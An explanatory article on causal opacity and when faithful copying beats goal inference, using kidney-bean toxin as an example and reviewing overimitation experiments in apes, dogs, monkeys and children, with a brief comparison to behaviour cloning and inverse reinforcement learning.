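# Causal opacity and when faithful copying beats goal inference

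## What is causal opacity, and why does it matter to someone learning by watching?

Causal opacity means that a learner cannot tell, by looking or reasoning, which steps of a procedure produce its result. Psychologists and anthropologists use the term when they study how people and other animals learn from one another. The same problem arises in robotics, where engineers train machines on human demonstrations. Anyone who learns by watching has to decide which steps to copy, and causal opacity makes that decision hard.

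Cooking dried red kidney beans is an everyday example. A practised cook soaks the beans for at least five hours, pours the water away, boils the beans hard for ten minutes, and then simmers them until they are soft. Someone watching can see that simmering softens the beans. The hard boiling has no visible effect of its own, and a slow cooker would soften the beans with less trouble. But raw kidney beans contain a toxic protein, phytohaemagglutinin, and slow cookers do not get hot enough to destroy it, according to Health Canada's *Lectins in Dry Legumes*. Extreme nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea usually begin one to three hours after eating undercooked beans. An old US government manual, the *Foodborne Pathogenic Microorganisms and Natural Toxins Handbook*, lists 20,000 to 70,000 units of toxin activity in raw beans and 200 to 400 in fully cooked ones. Beans heated only to 80°C may be more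 toxic than raw beans, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Warning and instructions for use of dried beans*.

### Ways of learning from the cook

Imitation, or faithful copying, means reproducing the demonstrator's actions, including steps whose purpose the learner does not understand. The imitator boils the beans for ten minutes because the cook did. Emulation means reproducing the result by whatever actions the learner thinks will achieve it. An emulator who takes the result to be soft beans may well use a slow cooker or another heat source that looks equivalent. Steaming, microwaving and roasting remove less of the toxin than soaking and boiling do, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Lectins in food*.

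Goal inference means working out what a demonstrator was trying to achieve, so as to plan one's own way of achieving it. It often leads to the same behaviour as emulation, but it takes more reasoning, because the learner has to consider why the demonstrator acted as she did in her circumstances, while an emulator needs only to look at the result. In *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation*, Gergely and Király describe an experiment with infants that they published with Bekkering in 2002. An adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free on the table, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, only 21% did, and most of the others pressed the lamp by hand. The infants seem to have recognised that an adult whose hands are full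 has a reason to use her head that doesn't apply to a child whose hands are free.

A learner can also ignore the cook and find a behaviour by trial and error, which is called individual learning. With kidney beans, an error can make the learner ill.

Researchers use a separate word, overimitation, for copying steps that an observer could see are unnecessary to the result. They usually study it by demonstrating irrelevant actions, which are steps designed to have no effect on the reward, such as tapping the top of a box before opening its door. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, define the word more broadly as near-identical reproduction of a whole sequence of actions, which would include the person who dutifully boils the beans. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it distinguishes copying a step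 that visibly has no purpose from copying one whose purpose is unknown. Marin and colleagues also point out that most of these experiments give the learner a visible result, such as a toy to take out of the box. No one at the stove can see the bean cook's most important result, a meal without toxin.

### Who cannot see the cause

Opacity depends on the observer as well as the procedure. In *Tradition and invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse (2022) call a sequence of actions causally opaque when the causal relations among its parts are not apparent to an observer. A food chemist watching the same cook would not find the boil opaque. Experimenters have varied what the observer can see by giving chimpanzees and children the same puzzle box with either opaque or clear walls.

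In the simplest case, only the learner is unaware of the toxin. The cook knows about it but has not thought to mention it, so the learner can ask, and copy the steps until the cook explains them.

Often the demonstrator does not know either. A cook who boils her beans because her mother did may not know why it matters, or may only be able to guess. Goal inference is especially limited here because it recovers what the demonstrator was trying to do, and this cook was never trying to destroy a toxin. Even a learner who understood her mind perfectly would find only a habit and a wish for soft beans. People may have only a partial understanding of whole technologies, too. A study of bow design among the Hadza, a foraging people, suggests that sophisticated tools can evolve even when their makers only partly understand them, according to *Cultural evolution*, an article in *Current Biology*. The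 traditional processing of cassava, a root that can release cyanide, may be another example.

Some steps have no physical mechanism to find. Jagiello and colleagues distinguish opacity that more physical knowledge would clear up from opacity that it could not. Their example is Jain worshippers in India who place a flower on an idol. When anthropologists asked why, worshippers gave many different meanings, and some said the act meant nothing and was just what Jains do. To a newcomer, placing a flower on an idol and boiling food hard before a long simmer can look alike, because skilled people do both with care and neither produces a visible change.

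A step's effect may also appear only after a long delay. If a decorator skips the primer, the wall looks good that evening, but the paint flakes two winters later. By then, damp, frost or cheap paint could also be to blame. Delay most impairs individual learning, which relies on connecting an outcome with the action that caused it. Symptoms of bean poisoning take one to three hours to appear, and even that is long enough for a diner to blame another dish. These conditions can also coincide, as when a long delay has kept the demonstrator from ever learning what the step does.

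Imitation researchers also use "opaque" in a sense unrelated to causes. In *What's Special about Human Imitation*, Subiaul (2016) calls an action visually opaque when the imitator cannot see its own body perform it. Pulling a face is opaque in this sense, while clapping is transparent. A visually opaque action is hard to copy even when its purpose is obvious, because the imitator has to match a movement it cannot see itself make to one it sees someone else make. Here "opacity" always means causal opacity.

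### When to keep a step

Whether learners copy more when causes are hidden is a separate question from whether they gain by doing so. Many psychologists hold that opacity prompts close copying, but Gergely and Király reject the idea that opacity alone is enough, and report that infants who used their heads on the lamp nearly always tried their hands as well. A short calculation helps with the second question, whether learners gain by copying.

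Let *p* be the chance that a step matters, *L* the loss if it did matter and the learner dropped it, and *c* the cost of performing it. The learner should keep the step if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

A learner can decide whether to copy a step by comparing the time it takes with the expected time lost by skipping it. Suppose a step takes two minutes, and the learner thinks there is a 5% chance that it matters, in which case skipping it would waste three hours. Skipping the step loses an expected 0.05 × 180 = 9 minutes and saves only 2, so the learner should copy it despite being 95% sure that it is useless. Skipping is better only when the chance that the step matters is below 2/180, or about 1.1%.

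The weak point of the rule is *p*. Opacity means that the learner cannot work out *p* from the procedure itself and has to estimate it from other evidence, such as how skilled the demonstrator is or whether every competent practitioner includes the step. A poor estimate hardly matters when the loss is very large compared with the cost, because almost any reasonable guess gives the same answer, but the rule offers little guidance when the two are close.

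The rule also treats each performance as a single occasion, but a learner who will repeat the procedure can also run a test. Suppose that leaving out the two-minute step once would show for certain whether it matters. The trial saves 2 minutes but carries an expected loss of 9, so the net expected loss is 7 minutes. There is a 95% chance that the learner can then skip the step for good, which saves an average of 1.9 minutes on each later repetition. The test therefore saves time on average for anyone who expects to repeat the job at least four more times. This is the best argument against copying for ever, but it holds only if a failure would be prompt, recognisable and survivable. A trial that looks successful proves nothing if the result shows up two winters later, and a fatal failure leaves no later repetitions in which to save time.

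Risk also builds up across steps. If a long recipe has five puzzling steps, each with an independent 10% chance of being essential, dropping any one of them is fairly safe. But the chance that all five are inessential is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a learner who drops all five will fail about two times in five. Learners who drop a step just because it is probably useless are mistaken if they don't also consider how much effort it takes to keep.

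Independence is a strong assumption, and real procedures depart from it in both directions. If the demonstrator is just fussy, the odd steps may all be useless together, and the chance of success could be as high as 90%. But one step may also establish a precondition for another, meaning a fact that must hold before an action will work. The Finnish Food Authority recommends soaking beans partly because it makes cooking safer and more consistent, so a learner who skips the soak may also make the boiling less effective.

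### What copying costs

The most obvious drawback of faithful copying is wasted effort. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012) note in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* that adults frequently copy a demonstrator's useless tool actions, even though this makes them less efficient. Useful steps can also take longer than necessary. Some food agencies advise boiling kidney beans for ten minutes and others for thirty. Ohio State University Extension's *Chow Line*, an advice service, explains that ten minutes at boiling point destroys the toxin, and the longer time is meant to ensure that the beans stay at that temperature for long enough. A copier who has only seen the thirty-minute version cannot tell how much of it is a safety margin.

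Copiers also reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes. The function of an unfamiliar tool is often hard to see, and *Social Learning in the Real-World*, a study of overimitation outside the laboratory, describes observers who face this problem as at the mercy of the demonstrator's competence. Anyone who later learns from the copier can pick up the same error. Researchers study this process with transmission chains, which are experiments or models in which each participant learns from the one before, like successive generations. If nobody in the chain can tell the error from the useful steps, faithful copying will preserve both.

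Copying can also fail when conditions change. Manufacturers heat canned kidney beans enough to destroy the toxin, so a cook who boils them for ten minutes out of habit only wastes a little time. But in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature, the same habit could make people ill if the beans are raw. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety advises special care at high altitude, and reports that the toxin was still active after beans had cooked at 85°C for an hour. An imitator wouldn't see the difference, because boiling water looks the same at any altitude. Someone who knew that the purpose was to heat the beans thoroughly would have a reason to use a pressure cooker.

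### The same choice for machines

Both strategies have counterparts in training machines from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning, the counterpart of imitation, trains a machine to choose the action that the demonstrator chose in similar situations. Training adjusts the machine's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes clear that this method involves no explicit model of a reward, a numerical measure of what the demonstrator wanted. Cloning can therefore pick up behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Its best-known weakness is that a small error can carry the machine into a situation that the demonstrator never faced, where it has no example to follow and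 makes further errors. Inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of goal inference, estimates the demonstrator's reward and then plans actions to maximise it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that this planning normally requires the machine to interact with its environment. A related method, inverse constraint learning, takes the reward as known and uses demonstrations to estimate the unstated limits that the demonstrator respected. A kitchen robot trained by cloning would boil the beans because the cook boiled them. A robot that had estimated a reward for tender beans and little time at the stove would use the slow cooker, unless the demonstrations had also led it to value boiling.

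## What happened when chimpanzees and children could see inside the box?

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box with a metal rod. Half of the demonstration was useless, which observers could see when the box had clear walls but not when it had opaque ones.

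The researchers expected the chimpanzees to imitate with the opaque box, copying the whole demonstration, and to emulate with the clear one, leaving out the useless half. They were less sure what children would do.

### The useless hole

Each box was about 20 centimetres across and had two holes, one in the top covered by a bolt and one in the front covered by a small door. The front hole opened into a sloping tube with the reward at the bottom. A rod pushed into the top hole hit a barrier that kept it from reaching the tube. In the clear box, an observer could see the barrier stop the rod.

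A human demonstrator first tapped the bolt on top of the box three times, pushed or dragged it out of the way, and put the rod into the hole. None of this helped her get the reward. She then opened the door at the front, put the rod in there, and drew out the reward.

The experimenters painted the tube black in both boxes and wrapped the chimpanzees' food in black plastic. Otherwise, a chimpanzee might have gone straight to the front of the clear box simply because it could see the food there.

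The chimpanzees were 12 wild-born animals, aged two to six, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Each watched three demonstrations before its first turn and one more before each of its next two turns. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box. Six animals started with the opaque box and six with the clear one, so that the experimenters could separate the effect of seeing inside the box from the effect of practice.

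Horner and Whiten counted how often each animal put the rod into either hole, and worked out what share of these insertions went into the top. An animal that poked each hole once would score 50%. They later ran the same experiment with 16 children. The medians were:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees that began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
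| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

### What the chimpanzees did

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box made more than half of their insertions into the useless hole, but almost stopped using that hole when the box was clear. Horner and Whiten's test statistic for this drop is the most extreme possible with six animals, so all six must have changed in the same direction.

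Practice cannot explain the drop, because the chimpanzees that began with the clear box ignored the top hole from the start. The fairest comparison is between the two groups on their first box, 59% for the opaque box against 0% for the clear one, since none of these animals had handled either box before. Horner and Whiten add that the difference was present on the first trial, before any animal could learn by trial and error.

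The chimpanzees that began with the clear box mostly went on ignoring the top hole when the walls became opaque. Horner and Whiten suggest that these animals carried over what they had learned about the inside of the box. If so, the opaque box was much less causally opaque to them than to the group that had not seen inside. A simpler explanation is that they may just have repeated what had worked, since most of them had already got food by going to the front, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

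It also does not show that changing the walls had no effect on this group. Three of the six animals used the top hole more once the walls were opaque, and the other three did not change. Horner and Whiten found no significant difference, but their test could not have reached significance with only three animals changing.

### Did they understand what they saw?

To see from the clear box that the top hole was useless, a chimpanzee had to understand that the rod must touch the food to move it and that a transparent barrier would stop the rod. If the chimpanzees understood neither of these things, something else about the clear box must have discouraged them from using the top hole. Horner and Whiten therefore gave the same 12 animals two further tests over the following weeks.

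In one test, about contact, each chimpanzee could pull one of two rakes, only one of which was touching a piece of food or in line to catch it. The median score was 80% correct over ten trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the other, about barriers, a rake lay in front of each of two boxes, and a transparent panel blocked the way to one of two pieces of banana. The median was 75% over eight trials, and three chimpanzees made no mistakes. Scores did not improve during either test, so the animals probably had not learned the answer along the way.

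These results make Horner and Whiten's interpretation much more plausible. A chimpanzee could produce them with only a rule of thumb that a tool has to touch the food. It would not need a theory of how objects affect one another, and Horner and Whiten do not say that chimpanzees have one. One weakness is that both tests came after the main experiment, in which some of the animals had already pushed a rod against a transparent barrier and got nothing.

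### What the children did

The children were three and four years old and came from two nurseries in Scotland. Their reward was a sticker. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show her how well they could do it. To discourage this, Horner and Whiten had the experimenter tell each child to do whatever was necessary to get the sticker, explain that she would not be able to see, and leave the room. A hidden camera recorded what happened.

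The children copied the useless actions even when they could see inside the box. Both groups of children scored slightly higher on their second box, whether it was clear or opaque, so there is no sign that clear walls made them copy less. They also copied in more detail than the chimpanzees did. The demonstrator had two ways of removing the bolt and two ways of opening the door, and the typical child always used the ones it had seen. Children usually put the bolt and door back in place before calling the experimenter, which removed any visible evidence of what they had done.

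Horner and Whiten suspect that children pay closer attention to what people do, and that three careful demonstrations made the useless actions look deliberate. In an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a useless action when the demonstrator followed it with "Oops". Horner and Whiten doubt that the children failed to understand the box, because other experiments had found that children of this age can tell which parts of a device matter. Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because children in the pilot work kept copying the useless actions even when the experimenters removed the bolt and the door. Later researchers have proposed several other explanations, most of them social.

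### Copying an action or copying a place

Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010), in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, accept that the chimpanzees used causal information, but not that they imitated. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so an animal could have learned from the demonstration only that the top of the box was a place to do something, and then poked the stick in without copying that action.

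Horner and Whiten checked how closely the animals copied the demonstrator. Half of the chimpanzees saw her lift the door, and the other half saw her slide it aside. Those that had seen her lift it lifted it themselves in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen her slide it. An independent coder watched recordings of six animals and correctly identified which method each had seen. Both groups worked on the same door, so the animals must have learned more than where to go.

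But the objection is about the useless part of the procedure, and the door was useful in both boxes. In the useless part, at the top of the box, most of the chimpanzees discovered that the rod would fit through a gap behind the bolt, so they didn't need to remove it. Only five removed it, and they did not consistently use the method they had seen. So there is no good evidence that any chimpanzee copied how the demonstrator handled the top of the box.

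Even the door result has another possible explanation. Clay and Tennie point out in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* that a door that lifts moves differently from one that slides, so a chimpanzee could reproduce the door's movement without copying the hand's. That would be a kind of emulation, aimed at an intermediate result. They cite an experiment in which chimpanzees copied how parts of an apparatus moved without having seen anyone move the parts.

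Tennie and colleagues tested 74 two-year-old children and 36 great apes, including chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, on puzzle boxes that each opened in two ways. The children showed evidence of copying on their first attempt. The apes showed some, but only when the researchers averaged their performance over several trials.

The objection is a good one against the claim that chimpanzees switch to imitation. It is weaker against the more basic finding that they kept a useless step when they could not see what it did and dropped it when they could. A learner can get by with remembering only the place if the details of the action don't matter much. A chimpanzee's own way of poking worked as well as the demonstrator's. But an apprentice who remembers only that the beans spend some time on the heat before the long simmer might never bring them to the boil.

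### How far to trust twelve chimpanzees

The effect was large and consistent, but it was observed in very few chimpanzees. Each order group had six, and only three of those saw any one combination of bolt and door methods. The chimpanzees were also young, and all lived at one sanctuary, where they had daily contact with people. Horner and Whiten argue that this contact was much less intense than a home-raised ape's, and that the animals spent most of their time with other chimpanzees.

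Clay and Tennie report that researchers have since repeated part of the result with captive orangutans, which did not overimitate either. This supports the finding that apes leave out a step they can see is useless. The evidence that apes keep the step when the walls are opaque still comes mainly from Horner and Whiten's animals. Very few studies have examined overimitation in other species, according to Mackie and Huber's *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task* (2023).

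An earlier experiment with orangutans had seemed to suggest the opposite. Call and Tomasello gave them an opaque box that they could open only by copying how a demonstrator moved a lever, and the orangutans failed. Horner and Whiten suspect that the lever movements were too small or too similar for an ape to tell apart, though they do not rule out a species difference.

### Copying brought no reward

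Poking the top hole did not help release the food in either box. The chimpanzees that poked it when the walls were opaque would have got the food sooner if they had ignored the first half of the demonstration. The experiment shows when chimpanzees keep a step they do not understand, but it cannot show that keeping such a step benefits them, because the experimenters chose a useless one.

The chimpanzees could not know that, and keeping the step may still have been sensible, since it took only a few seconds. But skipping it would have lost them little, even if the step had mattered. Each trial lasted up to five minutes, so an animal that went to the front first and failed could have gone back to the top. Because the time spent on the step and the possible loss from skipping it were both small, comparing *p* × *L* with *c* does not clearly favour copying or skipping.

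To test whether copying gets an animal more food, an experimenter would need a box in which the hidden step sometimes works, and would have to compare how much food the copiers and the skippers obtained. Call and Tomasello's lever box came closer to this test, because their orangutans could get the food only by copying, and they did not get it. Wild chimpanzees may face similar problems. Horner and Whiten suggest that they may learn to fish for termites differently from the way they learn to crack nuts, because part of what the tool does in a termite mound is hidden.

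### Bonobos and a box that would not open

Clay and Tennie designed a stricter test of whether apes copy actions. They worked with 46 bonobos at a sanctuary near Kinshasa and 77 children aged three to five at a science museum in Birmingham, five of whom declined to take part. A demonstrator made two odd gestures and then opened a small wooden box with a treat inside. In one version she rubbed the top of the box with the back of her hand, then rotated her wrist in the air beside it. In the other she traced a cross on the lid, then ran a finger around the groove. None of these gestures moved anything, so an observer could not copy the box's movements instead of the demonstrator's.

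After three demonstrations, the learner received a box that looked the same but did not open. Clay and Tennie wanted the usual ways of opening a box to fail, hoping that frustrated apes would then try the gestures.

Of the 53 children who saw the gestures, 42 copied at least one and 15 copied both. None of the 19 control children, who saw the box opened without gestures, made them. No bonobo copied anything. The bonobos pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten handed it back to the experimenter, apparently for help.

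With a sample this large, the difference between the species is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may be due to the setting. The adult stayed in the room during the test, which is known to make children copy more, although Horner and Whiten's children had copied when they were alone. The experiment also had no condition in which the learner could suspect that the gestures had a hidden effect. So it shows that bonobos leave out visibly pointless actions, as the chimpanzees did with the clear box, but it doesn't show what they would do if the causes were hidden.

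### Dogs

Many dogs do perform useless actions that they have seen a person perform. Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017), in *Exploring the evolutionary origins of overimitation*, showed dogs and dingoes a puzzle box with a lever that had no effect on how it opened. On the first trial, 75% of the dogs and 54% of the dingoes performed both the useless action and the useful one. Over four attempts, the animals used the lever less and became more successful at opening the box, according to the magazine Yale Scientific. Johnston and colleagues take this as clear evidence against overimitation, since the animals were learning from their own experience which action mattered.

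Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018), in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, find that conclusion surprising because most of the dogs had copied the lever action at first. They also question whether the dogs could have known that the lever was useless. A transparent wall may be enough to show this to a chimpanzee, which is skilled with tools, but a dog watching from a metre away has no obvious way of telling that a lever is not connected to anything. Without tests for dogs like Horner and Whiten's tests of contact and barriers, a researcher cannot be sure whether a dog is overimitating or reasonably suspects that the lever works.

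In their own experiment, Huber and colleagues moved the useless action well away from the food. The dog's owner went down on hands and knees, touched two coloured dots on the wall with her nose, and then used her nose to slide open a door more than a metre away, with a piece of sausage behind it. Other dogs saw the two actions in reverse order, or only one of them. Of the 45 dogs that saw someone touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with 2 of the 15 that did not see it. But the copying was loose. Only three dogs touched both dots in the right order, and the behaviour of most of the others can be explained by the owner having drawn their attention to the dots. Tennie and colleagues give a similar explanation for the chimpanzees and the top hole.

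In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) tested whether dogs perform useless actions because they misunderstand them. The owners of 53 dogs stepped into an empty box, opened a bucket containing a ball, and stepped into the box again. Some of the dogs had already tried both actions and learned what each one did. A control group of 28 dogs saw no demonstration.

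Dogs with this experience showed as much interest in the box as dogs without it. Both groups at least approached it on about 38% of the possible occasions, compared with 21% for the control group. Inexperienced dogs tended to go to the box before they had the ball, as if stepping into it might help, while experienced dogs tended to get the ball first and visit the box afterwards. Before they had the ball, experienced dogs did not go to the box significantly more often than the control dogs did.

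There seem to be two reasons why a dog performs a useless action. It may think the action helps to get the reward, in which case it stops with experience, much as the chimpanzees stopped when the box had clear walls. Or it may have a social reason, which remains after it knows the action is useless. A count of copied actions doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and most experiments report only the count.

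### Monkeys, and the right person to copy

In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) showed 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys a sequence of two actions followed by a reward. They varied how plausible it was that an action could have caused the reward, and how deliberately the demonstrator seemed to be acting. Both changes affected what both species copied. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that only the children may have taken the demonstrator's signals to mean that she was teaching them. The effect of physical plausibility fits with Horner and Whiten's result, since it suggests that monkeys, too, consider whether an action looks capable of producing the reward.

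Allen and Andrews (2024), in *How not to find over-imitation in animals*, argue that researchers have been looking for overimitation under the wrong conditions. They think children overimitate to learn the norms of their group, and that an animal doing the same would be selective about whom it copied and have little reason to adopt a human experimenter's habits. They conclude that some primates and members of the dog family may well be capable of overimitation. The dog experiments give this some support, because dogs copy useless actions more often from their owners than from strangers. However, Clay and Tennie cite two studies in which chimpanzees did not copy unfamiliar actions even from other chimpanzees.

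In Horner and Whiten's study, the children watched a member of their own species and the chimpanzees did not, which could account for part of the gap between them. This argument is strongest against the claim that only humans overimitate. It does not explain why the chimpanzees treated the two boxes differently, because they watched a human demonstrate both.

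## Why do children copy steps they can see are useless?

The children in Horner and Whiten's experiment could see the barrier that stopped the rod, and they put the rod into the top hole anyway. They may have misunderstood the box, or understood it well enough and copied for some other reason, such as pleasing the adult. The difference matters because a child who copies to please isn't responding to hidden causes.

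*The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) argues that children copy useless steps because they form a false belief about how the object works. It proposes that when a child watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, the child automatically takes everything the adult does to it as necessary to the result. Adults often reason this way on purpose when they watch someone operate a machine they don't know. On this view, children do it without choosing to, even when they can see that a step achieves nothing.

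If so, it should be very hard to stop children from copying the useless steps. A child who copies them only to be sociable should stop once an adult makes clear that he doesn't want them copied.

### Training children to spot silly steps

Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight see-through containers of a familiar kind, nearly always adding a useless step, such as tapping a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. Each time, he asked the children which actions he had needed to do and which were silly. He praised right answers and, for most of the containers, corrected wrong ones. The training also taught the children that this adult often did pointless things.

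He then brought in an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object with a toy turtle inside. Each child saw two of three such objects. On one he removed a bolt that had nothing to do with the turtle, and on another he turned a metal basket halfway round. After taking the turtle out and resetting the object, he told the child to get the turtle "however you want" and left the room.

Another 62 children had the same training but no demonstration. Few of them touched the useless parts, so the objects were not too hard for children of this age to work out. Among children who had watched the adult, the odds of using those parts (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 147 times as high for the bolt, 22 times as high for the basket and 5 times as high for the third object, a dome. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

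The children did not copy every detail. When the adult turned the basket by an awkward handle near its axis, 78% of the children who copied the turn used an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues argue that children who cared about efficiency would not have turned the basket unless they thought it necessary. But a child who thought the turn was part of a game would also have had no reason to use the awkward handle.

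To find out whether the children were only doing what they thought an experiment required, the experimenter told them that the study was over and gave them a prize. Then, apparently in a rush, he asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly with the basket and the dome. It did fall with the bolt, but children still removed the bolt four times as often as those who had seen no demonstration.

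The experimenter directly warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", like tapping with the feather, and told them to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as children who had heard no warning. Each child worked with either the bolt or the dome, so there were only about 15 children per object, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the warning. It would probably have detected an effect if nearly all the children had managed to follow the warning.

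### A gap between two objects

Lyons and colleagues also looked for a useless step that children would not copy. Before hearing the warning, the same 29 children watched the adult do something useless to one half of an object and then take a turtle out of the other half. Some children saw a connector joining the halves, while others saw a gap. The odds of copying were about five times as high when the halves were joined. When there was a gap, children did not use the useless part significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

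Even three-month-old babies seem surprised when one object appears to affect another without touching it. A child who copies for fun, or to be like the adult, has no obvious reason to care about a gap between the objects, so this result is the paper's best evidence that causal beliefs matter. But so few children took part that one child acting differently would probably have made the result statistically insignificant.

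*'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, reports a similar pattern in other experiments. In one, five-year-olds who were alone with a puzzle box often copied useless actions on the box, such as pushing a lever, but were less likely to copy clapping or tapping a tool against the hand.

The tool used for the useless step also seems to matter. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021), Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues asked 131 children aged nine and ten to get a sticker out of a narrow-necked bottle, which they could do by bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook. In the demonstration, an adult added a useless step, either making a loop in the other end of the pipe-cleaner or laying a piece of string round the bottle. More children copied the loop than the string. Frick and colleagues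 suggest that when a tool is useful in one step, its other uses look useful too, although a loop may also look more likely to help than a piece of string.

Their figures also raise a difficulty for the causal explanation. Before the demonstration, 69% of the children had got the sticker out unaided and about 41 had not. Yet 74 children copied the useless step, so at least 33 of them must have copied it after solving the problem themselves.

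### Children who know better

Some children copy a step and then rate it as silly. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) gave 94 children aged five to eight very simple tasks, such as opening a box or stacking blocks. The demonstrations included useless steps, such as tapping a lid twice before lifting it. Although the experimenter asked the children to be as quick as they could, 62% copied at least one useless step. Afterwards, the children rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly. Those who had copied a useless step rated it as slightly sillier than those who had left it out. This makes it unlikely that they believed the step was necessary, though some may have realised it was silly only by doing it.

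The 42 children who watched the demonstrator in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless steps, while the 52 who watched her on video copied 1.2. The video showed just as clearly what a tap on a lid does. Marsh and colleagues think children copied more in person because the live demonstrator offered more chance of social contact.

Whether children copy useless steps also depends on who stays in the room. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children watched two adults open the same container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left. Children tended to use the method of the adult who stayed, even if they had just seen the shorter method work. Small changes in wording also affect copying. Children copied more after "I will show you how to get the toy out" than after "I will show you one way to get the toy out".

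When Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform a useless step, most had no explanation, although they could easily explain the useful one. Marsh and colleagues report that only about 10% said the step helped to produce the result. Children also object when a puppet leaves out a useless step, sometimes after the puppet has reached its goal without it. They seem to think the puppet has broken a rule.

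Even Lyons's "experiment is over" test has had mixed results. When McGuigan and Robertson ran a similar test in 2015, children of about the same age switched to the efficient method, though most had copied the useless steps during the experiment. In another experiment, Lyons and other colleagues had children race an orangutan puppet to a reward, and the children repeatedly lost because they kept doing the useless steps. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children thought those steps were rules of the race.

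They conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings. When an adult is watching or says that everyone does it, children will copy even an action that could not physically affect the reward. When children are alone and focused on getting the reward, they mostly leave out such actions, but may keep those that touch the container. Causal doubt therefore seems to matter most when social pressure is low. It may also matter more for younger children, since the experiments that support Lyons's proposal mostly tested children under five.

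### Visitors to a zoo

If people copy useless steps only to satisfy an experimenter, they should stop when they don't know an experimenter is present. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten and colleagues put a transparent puzzle box among the public games at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a woman posing as another visitor moved a useless bolt, poked a rod into the hole beneath it, and then opened the box properly. She took out a note, laughed as she read it, put it back and moved on.

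Of 100 people who saw the woman's demonstration, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 who had not seen it did any of them. Adults copied as much as children, and nobody had realised it was an experiment. The comparison was not fully random, because visitors who reached the box before the woman could start were counted in the group without a demonstration. The researchers also counted only people who got the note out. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 84% and 15%.

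The zoo visitors were not trying to please a scientist, but they may still have thought the game was supposed to be played this way. The researchers asked them whether they had known they were being watched and who they thought the woman was, but not whether they thought the bolt mattered. It is also unclear how much the demonstrator's status matters. The zoo visitors copied the woman even though they thought she was someone like themselves. But Flynn and Smith (2012), in *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, found that adults copied useless steps even when they could earn money by being quick, and that fewer than half did so when they thought the demonstrator was a fellow participant.

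### Recent experiments

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, expected children to copy a useless step more often if two people performed it together, because coordinated action looks more like a convention. The 101 children, aged three to six, copied at similar rates whether they had watched one person or two. This counts slightly against a social explanation, but the task used a wooden box, so the children could not see that the step was useless.

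Marin and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and Li (2025) in which children aged five and six kept copying useless steps after a robot had shown them an efficient method. They also report conflicting results on whether children copy familiar people more than strangers. Part of the trouble is that many researchers score a child who taps once the same as a child who copies all three of the demonstrator's taps. A child who suspects that tapping helps might tap once to be safe, while a child who sees it as a ritual would probably try to match the number of taps.

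### A mistake or a sensible default?

Lyons and colleagues think that treating adults' actions as necessary usually serves children well, because so many of the objects around them are opaque. But in their account, a child who sees an adult perform a useless step cannot help believing that it is necessary. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) distinguish this from a milder account, in which children assume that every step is somehow relevant, copy them all at first, and may drop some later. Such a child only suspects that the bolt matters, but if moving it takes just a few seconds, even a weak suspicion may be reason enough to copy the step.

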